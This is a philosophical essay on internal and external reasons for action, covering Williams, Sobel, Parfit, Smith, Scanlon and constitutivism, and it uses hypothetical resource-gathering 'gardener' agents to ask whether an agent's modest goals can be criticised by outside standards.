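It would be odd to say that the drinker who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink the petrol. Yet if she drinks it, what she wanted and believed explains why, in the same way as if the bottle had contained gin. Williams denies that she has a reason to drink it, because he thinks claims about reasons concern a person's rationality as well as the explanation of her behaviour.

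On his account, an element of S gives no reason for an action if the element depends on a false belief, or if the agent wrongly believes the action would satisfy it. Both apply to the drinker. She wants to drink what is in this bottle only because she thinks it is gin, and drinking petrol would not satisfy her more general desire for gin.

Agents can therefore be wrong about their own reasons and can have reasons they don't know about. If the next bottle along contains gin, the drinker plausibly has a reason to pour from that one. Williams adds that the unknown fact must be fairly closely relevant to what she does, since otherwise we should say only that she would have a reason if she knew. He does not say exactly how relevant the fact must be.

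The drinker, like Lois with her contaminated fish, may be perfectly rational. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, describes rationality as making good use of the information one has or could reasonably be expected to get. An agent can therefore do badly by the corrected-goal standard without reasoning badly.

Williams corrects false beliefs and bad reasoning, but not selfishness or imprudence. He later defended this by saying that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right. Sobel objects that Williams gives no argument for this universal interest, although Williams demands one from people who claim that every deliberator is committed to morality. Sobel also thinks that a universal interest would not show what sound deliberation requires. Even if all rational people wanted to look at great works of art, it would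 not follow that sound deliberation has to take place in front of one. Sobel agrees that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts, but thinks Williams needs a better reason for saying so.

### How far deliberation can reach

In his later work, Williams says that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from her existing set of motivations. Such a route can involve much more than finding means to ends. People work out how to fit several aims together, for instance by pursuing one before another, and decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. Someone who wants an entertaining evening also has to decide what would count as one.

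Imagination can change S itself. Picturing what it would be like to satisfy a desire can make a person lose it or acquire new ones. Suppose the unlimited gardener pictured its neighbours' land with all 990 units gone and found that it no longer wanted so many plots. Williams would count this as deliberation. But if the gardener still wanted as many plots after picturing this, Williams's account does not imply that it must have made a mistake.

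Williams accepts that it is unclear where deliberation ends. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and thinks a good theory of practical reasoning should preserve this unclarity. This makes it hard to score an agent, because if some imaginative exercises would remove the limited gardener's limit and others would not, there may be no fact about whether its corrected-goal score is 100% or 1%.

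An agent can need something, even to survive, without having an internal reason to get it. Williams considers a man who persistently denies any interest in preserving his health. When we insist that he has a reason to take his medicine, we may suspect that at some level he wants to be well. If he really doesn't, and neither correcting his beliefs nor any amount of deliberation would change this, then he has no internal reason to take it. Williams stresses that we can seldom know all this about someone.

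### Owen Wingrave and the cruel husband

Williams takes his main example from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his existing motivations would lead him to enlist. If his family knew this and still insisted that there was a reason for him to join, they would mean an external reason. Williams suggests that claims of this sort are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

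Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* discusses another of Williams's examples, a husband who is harder to sympathise with than Owen. He is nasty to his wife, and sound deliberation could not connect anything in his S with treating her better. Williams accepts that this man has no reason to be nicer to her.

Williams accepts that we can call the husband cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and say that it would be much better if he changed. Williams objects only to the further charge that the husband is failing to respond to a reason he has. He calls the suggestion of irrationality in such cases "bluff".

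He later added that blame can create a reason. If the husband wants other people's respect, their blame may give him a new reason to behave better. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, explains that people can say someone has a reason in the hope of making it true. Many philosophers object that whether blame is appropriate depends on whether he deserves it, not on whether it works. Blame also wouldn't give a reason to a husband who cared about nobody's respect.

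### Versions of internalism

Williams's view is one version of internalism about reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in general form as the view that every reason for action must bear some relation R to some motivational fact M. M may concern what moves the agent to act or a state of mind such as a desire. R may require that the agent is actually motivated in this way, or only that it would be under certain conditions.

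| | Actual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Something now moves the agent, at least slightly, to do it | Something would move the agent to do it in certain conditions |
| State of mind | The agent now has a desire that doing it would serve | The agent would desire to do it in certain conditions |

A drinker who wants gin but hasn't noticed the bottle of it beside her seems to have a reason to pour from that bottle, though nothing yet moves her to. This makes the actual-motivation version implausible. The Humean theory of reasons, which is an actual-state version, easily explains her reason because she already wants gin.

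Counterfactual versions of internalism differ in the conditions under which an agent must be motivated to act for her to have a reason to act. Some conditions rule nothing out. For example, it is trivially true that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be motivated to do it were she motivated by all her reasons. Williams's condition is sound deliberation from the motivations an agent already has, so two agents with different motivations can both deliberate perfectly and end up with different reasons. Michael Smith thinks that fully informed agents would all converge on the same desires, in which case their initial motivations would not matter.

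Sobel compares two views of how an agent's corrected desires relate to its reasons. On one view, the agent has those reasons because of its corrected desires. On the other, the desires reliably indicate the reasons but do not create them, much as a groundhog's behaviour on Groundhog Day, an American custom, supposedly predicts how long winter will last without affecting the weather. Only the first view makes the standard internal, because if corrected desires merely indicate what is independently valuable, a judge who consults them is applying an external standard.

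### The argument from explanation

Williams's argument against external reasons relies on what he calls the explanatory dimension of reasons. If something is a reason for action, people must sometimes be able to act for that reason, and it must then help to explain what they do. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, sets out the standard reading of the argument roughly as follows:

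1. A consideration is a reason for someone to act only if believing it can motivate her to act.
2. Believing it can motivate her only if something in her motivational set could bring this about.
3. If the consideration is an external reason, nothing in her motivational set could bring this about.
4. So there are no external reasons.

Tilley (1997) argues that the first premise, correctly interpreted, follows from a claim its critics generally accept. But the argument is valid only if "can" means the same thing in the first two premises and "motivational set" means the same thing in the second and third. Finlay distinguishes two meanings of each term, which give four versions of the argument.

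| | The set contains only desires and similar states | The set also contains every disposition to be motivated |
|---|---|---|
| "Can" means "would if ideally rational" | Assumes that being rational never requires a new basic desire, which believers in external reasons may deny | Assumes that a rational agent's motives depend on the actual agent's dispositions, which is the point in dispute |
| "Can" means "would after sound deliberation" | Relies on the Humean theory of motivation, and ignores the possibility that deliberating produces a new basic desire | Makes the second premise trivial, so that the first amounts to the conclusion |

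Sobel finds a similar problem. Requiring only that a reason be able to move the agent in some possible situation excludes very little, because brain surgery could give someone an interest in counting blades of grass. If we also require the agent to be deliberating soundly from its existing motivations, the condition does exclude external reasons, but only because it has become a statement of internalism.

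Finlay thinks that Williams had a different argument in mind:

1. To say that a consideration is a reason for someone to act is to say that it explains why she would be motivated to act if she deliberated soundly.
2. It is a reason for her only if she could correctly reach this conclusion herself by deliberating.
3. An external reason would have to explain her motivation independently of anything in her motivational set.
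4. Nothing explains a person's motivation independently of her psychology, so she could never correctly conclude that she had an external reason.
5. So there are no external reasons.

This version does not require the Humean theory of motivation, because the set can include any disposition that helps to explain action. It also answers the objection that Owen might be disposed to do whatever he believes he has reason to do. If he came to believe that his family's military tradition was a reason to enlist, that belief could make him enlist. But this would not make the belief true, because the same disposition would have moved him whatever he believed he had reason to do.

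The first premise is the weak point. Finlay himself suggests that a reason may explain why to do something, or why doing it would be good in some respect, without explaining why anyone would do it. Someone who understands reasons this way can accept that reasons are explanations and still believe in external reasons.

Finlay's reading also seems to require agents to look for evidence about their own motives, which people rarely do when they deliberate. Queloz argues that Williams's considered view does not require this. A person's motivations can make something a reason for her without appearing in her reasoning, just as she needs eyes to see but does not see her own eyes. For example, someone moved by the thought that every human being deserves equal consideration need not add that she happens to care about equality.

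Internalists also argue from differences in taste. One person has a reason to buy chocolate ice cream and another to buy strawberry, apparently because they want different things, and the simplest theory may be that all reasons depend on what people want. Julia Markovits argues by analogy with belief. Apart from reasons that come from the senses, she says, what we have reason to believe depends only on what we already believe and on standards of good reasoning, so what we have reason to do should depend in the same way on what we already want. Brunero replies with the case of a physician who negligently fails to check a patient's allergies. She had reason to believe that the drug would do harm, even if nothing she already believed pointed to it. And a physician who knows that the drug will do harm is still open to criticism if she doesn't care. Brunero concludes that none of the recent arguments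 he examines gives sufficient reason to accept internalism.

### What counts as deliberating well

In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Christine Korsgaard agrees that reasons must be able to motivate rational people, but denies that this limits what reason can require. If reason required concern for others, anyone who lacked that concern would be irrational. We can conclude from someone's indifference that they have no reason to help only if we already assume that reason doesn't require concern for others.

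This is a strong objection to anyone who argues from an instrumentalist account of rationality. It is less clearly an objection to Williams, who later wrote that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard's paper. If all agents had a capacity for practical reason that, properly exercised, would lead them to be moved by a consideration, he would count that consideration as an internal reason for everyone. He insists only that somebody has to argue that agents have such a capacity. So internalism alone does not rule out that the limited gardener has an overriding reason to gather resources. A critic could try to show that sound deliberation leads every agent to want resources more than anything that stands in the way, but the gardener's 1% is no evidence of that.

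McDowell (2012) responds to Williams in *Might there be external reasons?*, first published in 1995. According to Finlay, McDowell objects that a person may come to see things correctly through something more like conversion than reasoning. The standard of correctness would then be how a virtuous person sees things, and the cruel husband might not be able to reach that view by deliberating from what he now cares about.

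Williams conceded to McDowell that he had been wrong to single out "irrational" as the crucial criticism. But he maintained that a statement about someone's reasons must be specifically about that person. On this view, if we observe that a virtuous man would be kind to his wife, we have described virtue but not yet the husband's reasons.

Williams also pointed out that people's faults can give them reasons that a virtuous person would lack. In an example from Gary Watson, a squash player who has just lost is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he crossed the court to shake hands. His anger gives him a reason to stay where he is, which a virtuous loser would not have.

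### Reasons that deliberation would destroy

Similar examples pose a problem for Williams. Sobel calls a reason "fragile" if an agent would lose it by becoming an ideal deliberator. He imagines a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. Someone who has not tried it has a reason to do so, but she would lose that reason if she knew exactly what it was like, so full information would not motivate her to try it. Sobel concludes that Williams's version of internalism is false.

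He treats the corrected agent as an adviser rather than concluding that reasons are independent of what agents want. On his view, we should ask what the fully informed person would recommend to her uninformed self, not what she would want to do in her own position. She would recommend trying the taste, and a calm version of the squash player would advise the angry one to stay on his own side of the court.

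Williams could reply that these are not real reasons. He requires an unknown fact to be closely relevant to what the agent does, and Finlay suggests that Williams would use this requirement to exclude reasons that exist only because someone cannot deliberate soundly. But the squash player's reason to keep his distance seems as real as any, so it is better to accept the change. The correction still starts from the agent's own motivations, though it remains unclear why a corrected agent should care what its uncorrected self does.

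### Lillehammer's dilemma

All these versions rely on a standard of sound deliberation. Lillehammer (2000) argues in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* that internalists face a problem whether or not that standard depends on what the agent now wants.

Suppose that what counts as sound deliberation depends on the agent's own desires. Sound deliberation might then mean following whatever principles the agent wants to follow. But an agent might want to follow a principle that nobody could apply, such as acting only on false beliefs, which would require true beliefs about which of its beliefs were false. Sound deliberation might instead mean whatever thinking satisfies the agent's desires, but muddled thinking sometimes does that by luck without being sound. Connie Rosati has a subtler proposal about what is good for a person, which Sobel discusses. Roughly, an ideal viewpoint has authority for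 someone only if she would care about its verdicts when thinking in the best conditions she can normally attain. This avoids the problems with the cruder versions, but an internalist who adopted it would still have to say what makes some conditions better than others.

Suppose instead that the standard does not depend on what the agent wants. Lillehammer argues that a requirement to deliberate in a certain way, whatever one wants, is an external reason for action, because deliberating is itself an action. Internalists would then be relying on a kind of reason they deny exists. He doesn't think they can avoid this by saying that the requirement concerns belief and not action, because an agent may have no internal reason to do the thinking that forming good beliefs requires.

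An internalist can reply that a standard for deliberation is not the same as a reason to meet it. A judge can work out what the gardener would want if it reasoned without error, and need not assume that the gardener has a reason to deliberate at all. Sobel recommends a similar separation, in which an agent's motivations determine its reasons but not what counts as sound deliberation. Lillehammer could then ask why the results of sound deliberation should matter to an agent that has no reason to deliberate soundly. Williams's appeal to a universal interest in getting things right would answer this if he could show that such an interest exists.

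Even if Lillehammer is right, the external requirement he identifies concerns how an agent thinks. It does not by itself make resources or influence valuable to an agent that cares about neither. The corrected-goal standard may therefore be less purely internal than Williams hoped, but it is still very different from a count of units or plots.

### What an outside judge can say

An internalist judge can tell an agent that it is wrong about its own reasons. She can tell a gardener worried about poisoned soil that the eleventh unit is harmless, and that the gardener has always had a reason to take it. She can tell the unlimited gardener that it has a reason to stop seizing its neighbours' units, even though it does not care about their property, because the seizures will provoke the neighbours into destroying its plots.

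She has nothing left to correct once the agent has its facts right and has thought and imagined clearly. If the limited gardener has pictured 2,000 tended plots and still prefers its limit, she cannot say that its own reasons favour taking more. She also cannot find a reason for the unlimited gardener to stop if it has nothing to fear from its neighbours and still doesn't care about their losses.

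When a man refuses his medicine, we assume that he really wants to be well. Such guesses about people are often right, because most people want to be healthy. A judge who assumes that every agent really wants more resources at some level has much less basis for the guess when the agent is an artificial gardener, which might have been built without any of the wants that people share.

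## External reasons: standards that do not depend on what the agent wants

An externalist about reasons thinks that an agent can have a reason to do something even if no amount of sound deliberation from its own motivations would lead it to do so. On this view, the neighbours' ownership of the other 990 units could be a reason for the unlimited gardener to leave those units alone. Externalists accept that people often want to do what they have reason to do, but think the reason would exist without the desire.

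Externalists disagree about whether desires matter at all. The strongest form of externalism, which Heathwood calls the value-based view in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, holds that objective facts about value provide every reason and desires provide none. A hybrid view accepts both sources, so the unlimited gardener's wish for more plots may count for something against its neighbours' claims. On the value-based view the wish counts for nothing, though whatever is good about tended plots might still count.

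Even if Williams's argument against external reasons fails, that does not show that there are any. The usual positive case begins with morality.

### Three claims that conflict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the interest in external reasons to a conflict between three claims.

| Claim | Content | What rejecting it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Humean theory of reasons | A person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her desires | A single, familiar source for all reasons |
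| Moral rationalism | If an act is wrong for a person, she has a reason not to do it | The assurance that a wrongdoer always has a reason to stop |
| Moral absolutism | Some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want | The conviction that genocide is wrong whatever the person ordering it wants |

Suppose that ordering a genocide served some of Hitler's desires and frustrated none of them. Moral absolutism implies that it was still wrong for him to order it, and moral rationalism implies that if it was wrong, he had a reason not to. But the Humean theory implies that he had such a reason only if refraining would have served one of his desires, which we have supposed it wouldn't. So if such a man is possible, at least one of these three claims is false.

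Foot gave up moral rationalism. On her view, we can condemn Hitler's genocide as wrong while admitting that he may have had no reason to refrain. Critics object that blaming people implies that they had reason to act differently. But we rarely blame someone for ignoring a reason to save for retirement, so blame must require more than an ignored reason. Perhaps it requires only that the act came from a character lacking certain concerns. If so, a wrongdoer can deserve blame without having ignored any reason.

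There are two ways to give up moral absolutism. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman hold that moral duties vary with what the agent is like. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce hold that moral claims are false because they presuppose external reasons, which don't exist. On their view, it isn't true that the genocide was wrong. Many philosophers find this harder to accept than external reasons, so they reject the Humean theory.

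Schroeder tried to keep all three claims by denying that the man in the example is possible. If avoiding wrongdoing would serve a person's desires no matter what that person wants, everyone has a reason to avoid it, and the reason still comes from desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this approach because some possible sets of desires seem to give a person no reason to keep a promise to someone too weak to retaliate, or to confess to a crime for which a court has already convicted someone else.

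It also matters how strong the reason is. Lord and Plunkett (2017), in *Reasons internalism*, distinguish a weak moral rationalism, on which moral reasons always give a person some reason to act, from a strong one, on which decisive moral reasons are decisive overall. A reason against genocide as faint as Schroeder's reason to eat your car would satisfy the weak version, but few moral rationalists would be content with that. Externalists also need to explain the reason's strength, because the three-way conflict shows at most that the man has a reason to refrain, and a reason that applies to everyone could still be weak.

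Someone who already doubts the authority of morality may not be troubled by any of this, so Thomas Nagel and others have looked for similar cases in prudence. If a woman is going to Israel in six months and will regret not knowing Hebrew, she seems to have a reason to study it now, even if she does not yet care about her later regret. Many people who would say that a villain isn't ignoring any reasons find it hard to say the same of her if she doesn't study.

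### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Derek Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is about prudence. A man cares equally about how he will feel on every future day, except that he is indifferent to how he will feel on Tuesdays. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much each would hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar.

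Parfit uses the case against subjectivism, his name for theories on which all of an agent's reasons depend on its desires. The argument has three premises:

1. The man makes no factual mistake, and his preferences are consistent with one another.
2. If subjectivism is true, a preference that involves no factual mistake or inconsistency is beyond criticism.
3. His preference is open to criticism, because the fact that an ordeal falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

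It follows that subjectivism is false.

Michael Smith challenged the first premise. Sobel reports in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that Smith argued that the man draws an arbitrary distinction between Tuesdays and other days, which makes his desires less coherent and unified than they would otherwise be, so a subjectivist could criticise him for incoherence. Parfit replied that we can call the distinction arbitrary only if we already believe that we have a reason to care less about an ordeal if it is less painful, but not if it falls on a Tuesday. These are claims about which features of an ordeal give people reasons to care about it, and Parfit thought subjectivists were not entitled to them.

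Sharon Street challenged the third premise in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). Her "ideally coherent eccentrics" have values that are bizarre but fit together perfectly and rest on no mistake. They include a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and a man who lives to count blades of grass. She argues that we tend to picture such a person as an ordinary human being with an odd obsession, and to suspect that at some level he wants what the rest of us want. If we take the description seriously, we have to imagine something more like an alien, and it becomes much less obvious that this creature is mistaken about its own reasons.

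Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out how Street applies this to Parfit's man. She considers two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he desperately wants the pain to stop and regrets having scheduled it. His earlier self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week, and what seems objectionable may be how one agent treats the other.

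In the other version, his attitude stays the same on Tuesday. Street imagines a creature called Indy, who evolved to be detached from pain every Tuesday. He still has the sensation on those days, but he does not suffer from it in the usual way, so choosing Tuesday for his operation looks sensible.

Chappell objects that Indy's Tuesdays really do feel different, so his preference may have nothing to do with the day as such. Even in a dungeon with no calendar, Indy could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. To isolate the preference Parfit had in mind, Chappell offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the suffering in either case, and on Tuesday it will also make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent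 to Tuesday suffering. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man first seemed.

This is a good reply to the story of Indy, but the argument still depends on an intuition about a creature that is very hard to imagine. Lord and Plunkett list several cautions about such intuitions, two drawn partly from Street. We need to be sure that we are imagining the agent as described, and that we are judging the agent's reasons and not something else, such as whether the outcome would be good. Someone who recoils from the Tuesday option may mainly be thinking how terrible that day would be.

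Street's defence also works better for Indy than for Caligula. Filling in Indy's psychology removes the suffering that made his choice seem mad, but no detail about Caligula's psychology makes his victims suffer less. Street can say that we have excellent reasons to stop Caligula. But on her view he may have no reason to stop, and many externalists consider that enough to reject the view.

### The agony argument

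In Parfit's original story, the man minds pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. He will then have a strong desire to escape it. Can that future desire give him a reason now? Parfit's later book *On What Matters* (2011) relies on the answer in a more general argument:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Someone could deliberate ideally and still have no present desire to avoid future agony.
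3. If subjectivism is true, a person's reasons depend only on her present desires, or on the desires she would now have after deliberating ideally.
4. So if subjectivism is true, the person in the second premise has no reason to avoid future agony.
5. So subjectivism is false.

Parfit agreed that agony involves an attitude as well as a sensation, but he held that a person need not have that attitude before the agony begins. This was his reply to the objection that nothing counts as agony unless the person wants it to stop. He also distinguished disliking a sensation from having a desire about it, since we can dislike only what we are feeling now but can have desires about next week. He held that we have no reason to like or dislike any sensation, but that when we do dislike one, our dislike makes the experience bad and gives us a reason to avoid it.

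Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, and argues that subjectivists can explain why. He sees little reason why a subjectivist who appeals to desires couldn't also appeal to dislikes. Dislikes may even be better suited to the explanation, because subjectivists usually give authority to desires that are accurately informed about their objects, and nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it.

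That explains present agony. For future agony, Sobel proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, under which anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. The woman going to Israel will have a reason to speak Hebrew when she arrives, so she has a reason to study it now. Likewise, someone who will later have a reason to escape agony has a reason now to prevent it.

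Parfit might have objected that this principle is an external standard, because it requires people to care about their future desires even if they don't. Sobel replies that subjectivists have always accepted some such requirements, including the ban on circular preferences. His principle does not tell anyone what to want in the first place. It applies only once a person comes to care about one thing rather than another, which she may do for no good reason. If philosophers insist on calling the resulting view objectivist, he thinks subjectivists should keep the view even if they have to stop calling it subjectivist.

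The principle is open to dispute. Nagel asked why someone who must take account of her own future desires need not also take account of other people's. Sobel answers that the person is a single agent who exists over time, so her future desires are hers in a way that a stranger's are not. Another objection is that if future desires matter, past desires would seem to matter too, yet a man of fifty has no reason to drive a fire truck because he wanted to at five. Sobel can reply that a desire gives ultimate reasons only if it is about what is happening when the person has it, so the boy's desire about his distant future never gave the man such a reason.

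The hardest cases arise when an agent's present values oppose its future ones. Suppose the limited gardener learns that its designer will remove its limit on Friday. On Friday it will have a reason to want far more than 10 units, so by the Reasons Transfer Principle it seems to have a reason to start hoarding on Thursday, contrary to its present values. Sobel admits that such cases need more discussion than he gives them.

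Even with this gap, his reply greatly reduces what the agony argument can establish. Parfit thought that dislikes we have no reason for can create reasons, so the agony argument leaves open that every reason comes from attitudes agents happen to have at some time. It does not show that the limited gardener has a reason to take an eleventh unit, unless the gardener will one day want it. It also does not show that a machine that never dislikes what it feels has any reasons.

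Chappell finds the agony argument persuasive but more ambitious than it needs to be. In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), he points out that it also counts against nihilists, who think that nobody has any reasons. He suggests objecting instead to the reasons that subjectivism implies people *do* have. If torturing a puppy would best serve Bob's desires, a subjectivist seems committed to saying that he should torture it. A nihilist is not committed to this, and neither is Williams, because he does not hold that every motivation gives a reason.

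### Would fully informed agents agree?

Smith hoped to get the results that externalists want while keeping the connection between reasons and desires. He argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what an agent has reason to do depends on what it would want itself to do if it were fully informed and had resolved the conflicts among its desires. He was optimistic that all agents who met these conditions would have the same desires, whatever they wanted at first. If so, even a man whose actual desires all favour genocide has a reason not to order it, because he would want himself not to if he met the conditions.

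Joyce accepts Smith's account of reasons but not his optimism that rational agents would converge on the same desires. He argues that the desires an agent ends up with depend on the desires it started with. Two people who want different things can learn how to get what they want and what it would be like to have it, and still want different things. If desires don't converge, then on Smith's account different agents have different reasons, and there may be none that everyone shares. Joyce thinks that morality needs shared reasons, so he concludes that moral claims are false.

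Smith's best evidence was that moral argument often produces agreement, as it has about slavery. But humans start with many of the same desires, so Joyce would also expect them to agree a good deal. We would learn more from agents that started with very different desires.

Neither gardener has any false beliefs. The unlimited gardener has only one final goal, so it has no conflict to resolve. The limited gardener's wish for plots conflicts with its limit once it reaches 10 units, but it has already settled that conflict in favour of the limit. Smith might reply that a limit of exactly 10 is as arbitrary as indifference to Tuesdays. Even if it is, the gardener could make its desires more unified either by dropping the limit or by dropping its interest in plots and holding none. Coherence does not favour either change over the other, and few agents have more unified desires than one that wants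 only plots.

Convergence may still be possible, since Smith might find a richer idea of coherence that moves every agent toward the same desires. But the richer the idea becomes, the more it looks like an independent view about what is worth wanting, and an agent could fall short of it without being incoherent in any ordinary sense.

### Missing a reason without being irrational

If external reasons exist and the unlimited gardener ignores one, it is still not necessarily irrational on T. M. Scanlon's view. Scanlon believes in reasons that do not depend on desires, but in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he holds that people are irrational in the clearest sense when their attitudes fail to fit their own judgements about their reasons. A woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to apologise but does not intend to is irrational in this sense. Williams's cruel husband sees no reason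 to be kinder to his wife. If there is such a reason, he is wrong, perhaps badly, but he is not irrational in this sense because his attitudes agree with his judgement.

The same idea appears in Scanlon's account of which attitudes can be based on reasons. In a passage quoted in Smith's *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Scanlon describes these attitudes, such as fear and intention, as ones that an ideally rational person would have whenever she judged that there was sufficient reason for them, and would lose when she judged that there was not. The standard is her own judgement, even if that judgement is mistaken.

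Parfit used "irrational" more broadly than Scanlon, so he could apply it to the man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. If that man sincerely judges that Tuesday pain does not matter, he is not irrational in Scanlon's sense. Parfit and Scanlon could agree on every fact about the man's reasons and disagree only about which faults count as irrational. Finlay has proposed that we can truly tell a sadist that his victim's pain is a reason to stop, because our own concern for the victim sets the context, but that the sadist can ignore this reason without being irrational.

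Someone who accepts external reasons can therefore say that the unlimited gardener is pursuing the wrong thing, if the neighbours' claims outweigh whatever is good about the extra plots. She needs another premise to say that the gardener is also irrational. She might show that the gardener takes the units despite judging that it ought to leave them alone. Or she might defend a broader account of rationality, on which an agent that has the relevant facts must also respond to the reasons they provide. If the gardener makes no judgements about reasons, only the second option is available.

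To call the gardener unintelligent, a defender of external reasons must also show either that missing the reason makes it worse at predicting, planning and choosing means, or that intelligence includes recognising what is worth pursuing. The man who ignores future Tuesdays may be excellent at comparing hospitals and negotiating dates. His indifference will cause him a great deal of pain, but it need not make him worse at getting what he wants. Bostrom cites him for a similar purpose in discussing artificial agents.

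Even if critics of the limited gardener showed that the gardener had a decisive external reason to take more units, their argument would still have the same two gaps.

### Which yardsticks external reasons support

Williams complained that claims about external reasons were bluff, and part of the worry is that nothing seems to constrain them. If a reason need not connect with anything the agent wants, a critic could claim that everyone has a reason to hold at least 11 units, and it would be hard to know how to check this. Parfit's account does not help much, because he thought that a reason is a fact that counts in favour of something, and that we cannot explain "counts in favour of" in other terms.

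Smith objects that we can explain what a reason is, at least for beliefs, where a reason is roughly evidence that the belief is true. He finds Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal to extend this account to other attitudes promising. On her proposal, a reason to admire someone is evidence that she is admirable, and a reason to desire something is evidence that it is desirable. So a critic who thinks the limited gardener has a reason to want an eleventh unit needs evidence that it would be desirable for the gardener to have one.

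Value-based externalists accept a similar constraint, since their claims about reasons are only as plausible as their claims about what is valuable, and we can argue about those. External reasons therefore most naturally support an external standard of independent value, meaning how much good an agent does, whether or not it cares about doing good.

This standard can give very different results from counting plots. Suppose each tended plot feeds one person, and that the neighbours would have used their 990 units to tend 1,980 plots themselves. If the gardener keeps its limit, it feeds 20 people and the neighbours feed 1,980. If it takes everything, it feeds all 2,000 and the neighbours feed nobody. The same number of people are fed either way, but only the second case involves theft. Tending only 1% of the plots would therefore not show that the gardener had done too little good. But if the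 neighbours were going to leave their units idle, an externalist could argue that the gardener's limit left 1,980 people hungry, and that this was a serious failing even though the limit was what the gardener wanted.

Even if some reasons are external, a critic who measures success by wealth or influence has to show that having it is valuable in itself or reliably leads to something that is. It is hard to believe that wealth locked in a shed is valuable in itself. Whether wealth or influence leads to something valuable depends on what the agent would do with it. If Street's Caligula gained more influence, he would use it to make more people suffer, so he would do worse by the standard of independent value.

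## Constitutivism: aims that every agent has

People dispute claims about what is valuable as much as the external reasons based on them. Constitutivists hope to avoid these disputes by finding an aim that every agent has simply by acting, so that a critic could hold any agent to it. If that aim were gathering resources, or something that required gathering them, the limited gardener's refusal of an eleventh unit would be a failure by a standard that the gardener could not disown.

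### Ladders and chess

Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, imagines questioning someone who is building a ladder. The ladder should have sides because otherwise there would be nowhere to attach the rungs, and it should have rungs because otherwise nobody could climb it. If we then ask why anyone should be able to climb it, there is no further reason to give. Climbing is what ladders are for, and a person who doesn't see why a ladder should be climbable doesn't know what a ladder is.

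So a ladder that nobody can climb is defective as a ladder. By contrast, a house painted fluorescent purple may be ugly, but it shelters people just as well, and its owner can sensibly ask why she should care how it looks.

Chess is a better model for action than a ladder, which does nothing and has no reasons. Every chess player has to seek checkmate or at least a draw. One objection is that people sometimes play to lose, for instance against a child. Katsafanas replies that they are playing a variant of chess, or a more complicated activity in which a further aim takes priority over checkmate. An ordinary player can also put off an easy checkmate to try out a new strategy, as long as she doesn't give up on winning altogether.

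This reply is reasonable. But if we describe every exception as a different activity, we protect the claim that all chess players seek checkmate partly by making it less informative about what people at chessboards are trying to do. The same could happen to a claim about what all agents seek.

### From an aim to a standard

The general argument has two premises:

1. Every action has a certain aim, and having that aim is part of what makes it an action.
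2. If an agent has an aim, achieving it is a standard of success for the agent and gives the agent a reason to do what would achieve it.

It follows that every agent has a reason to do what would achieve the aim of action, whatever else it wants.

The second premise applies to every aim, so someone who aims to eat cake has some reason to eat it. The aim of action is special only because every agent has it. The resulting reason need not be strong, and Katsafanas accepts in *Constitutivism* that other reasons could in principle always outweigh it.

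Raz would reject the second premise, since he denied that adopting an end creates a reason to pursue it. Katsafanas answers objections of this kind by arguing that constitutivists need only the wide-scope requirement, on which an agent must either give up an aim or take the means to it. An agent cannot give up the aim of action and keep acting, so it can comply only by taking the means. But if Bratman is right that an agent loses the reason to be coherent when it cannot revise its ends, constitutivists cannot use this reply.

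Velleman (1996) argues in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* that we do not have to choose between internal and external reasons. A reason that comes from the aim of action depends on something in the agent, as Williams required, yet it applies to every agent.

Velleman also explains why it isn't enough to say that all actions aim at whatever there is reason to do. He compares this to sending someone to hunt for "the quarry" without saying which animal it is, or asking her to win a game without saying what counts as winning. These descriptions are accurate, but they give her nothing to aim for. A constitutivist therefore has to describe the aim of action without using words like "reason" or "success".

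The safest candidate is taking the means to one's ends. To act is to try to bring something about, and nobody can do that without aiming to take at least some of the necessary means available. Katsafanas thinks that if anything is constitutive of agency, this is. But both gardeners take suitable means, as does any coherent agent with any goal, so a constitutivist who wants to criticise either of them needs an aim that requires more than this.

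### Velleman on self-understanding

Velleman starts from an observation by Elizabeth Anscombe that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to watch themselves. Someone walking to her office doesn't need to study her feet to find out where she is going. As Katsafanas reconstructs it, Velleman's argument then runs as follows:

1. The best explanation of this knowledge is that agents want to know what they are doing.
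2. This desire draws them towards actions they would understand and away from actions that would puzzle them. A woman who wants coffee would understand pouring herself a cup, but not pouring the pot down the sink.
3. Once she expects to pour a cup, her desire to know what she is doing pushes her to fulfil the expectation, so the expectation tends to make itself true.
4. Intentional actions just are the behaviour that such expectations cause, so a desire for self-knowledge lies behind every one of them.

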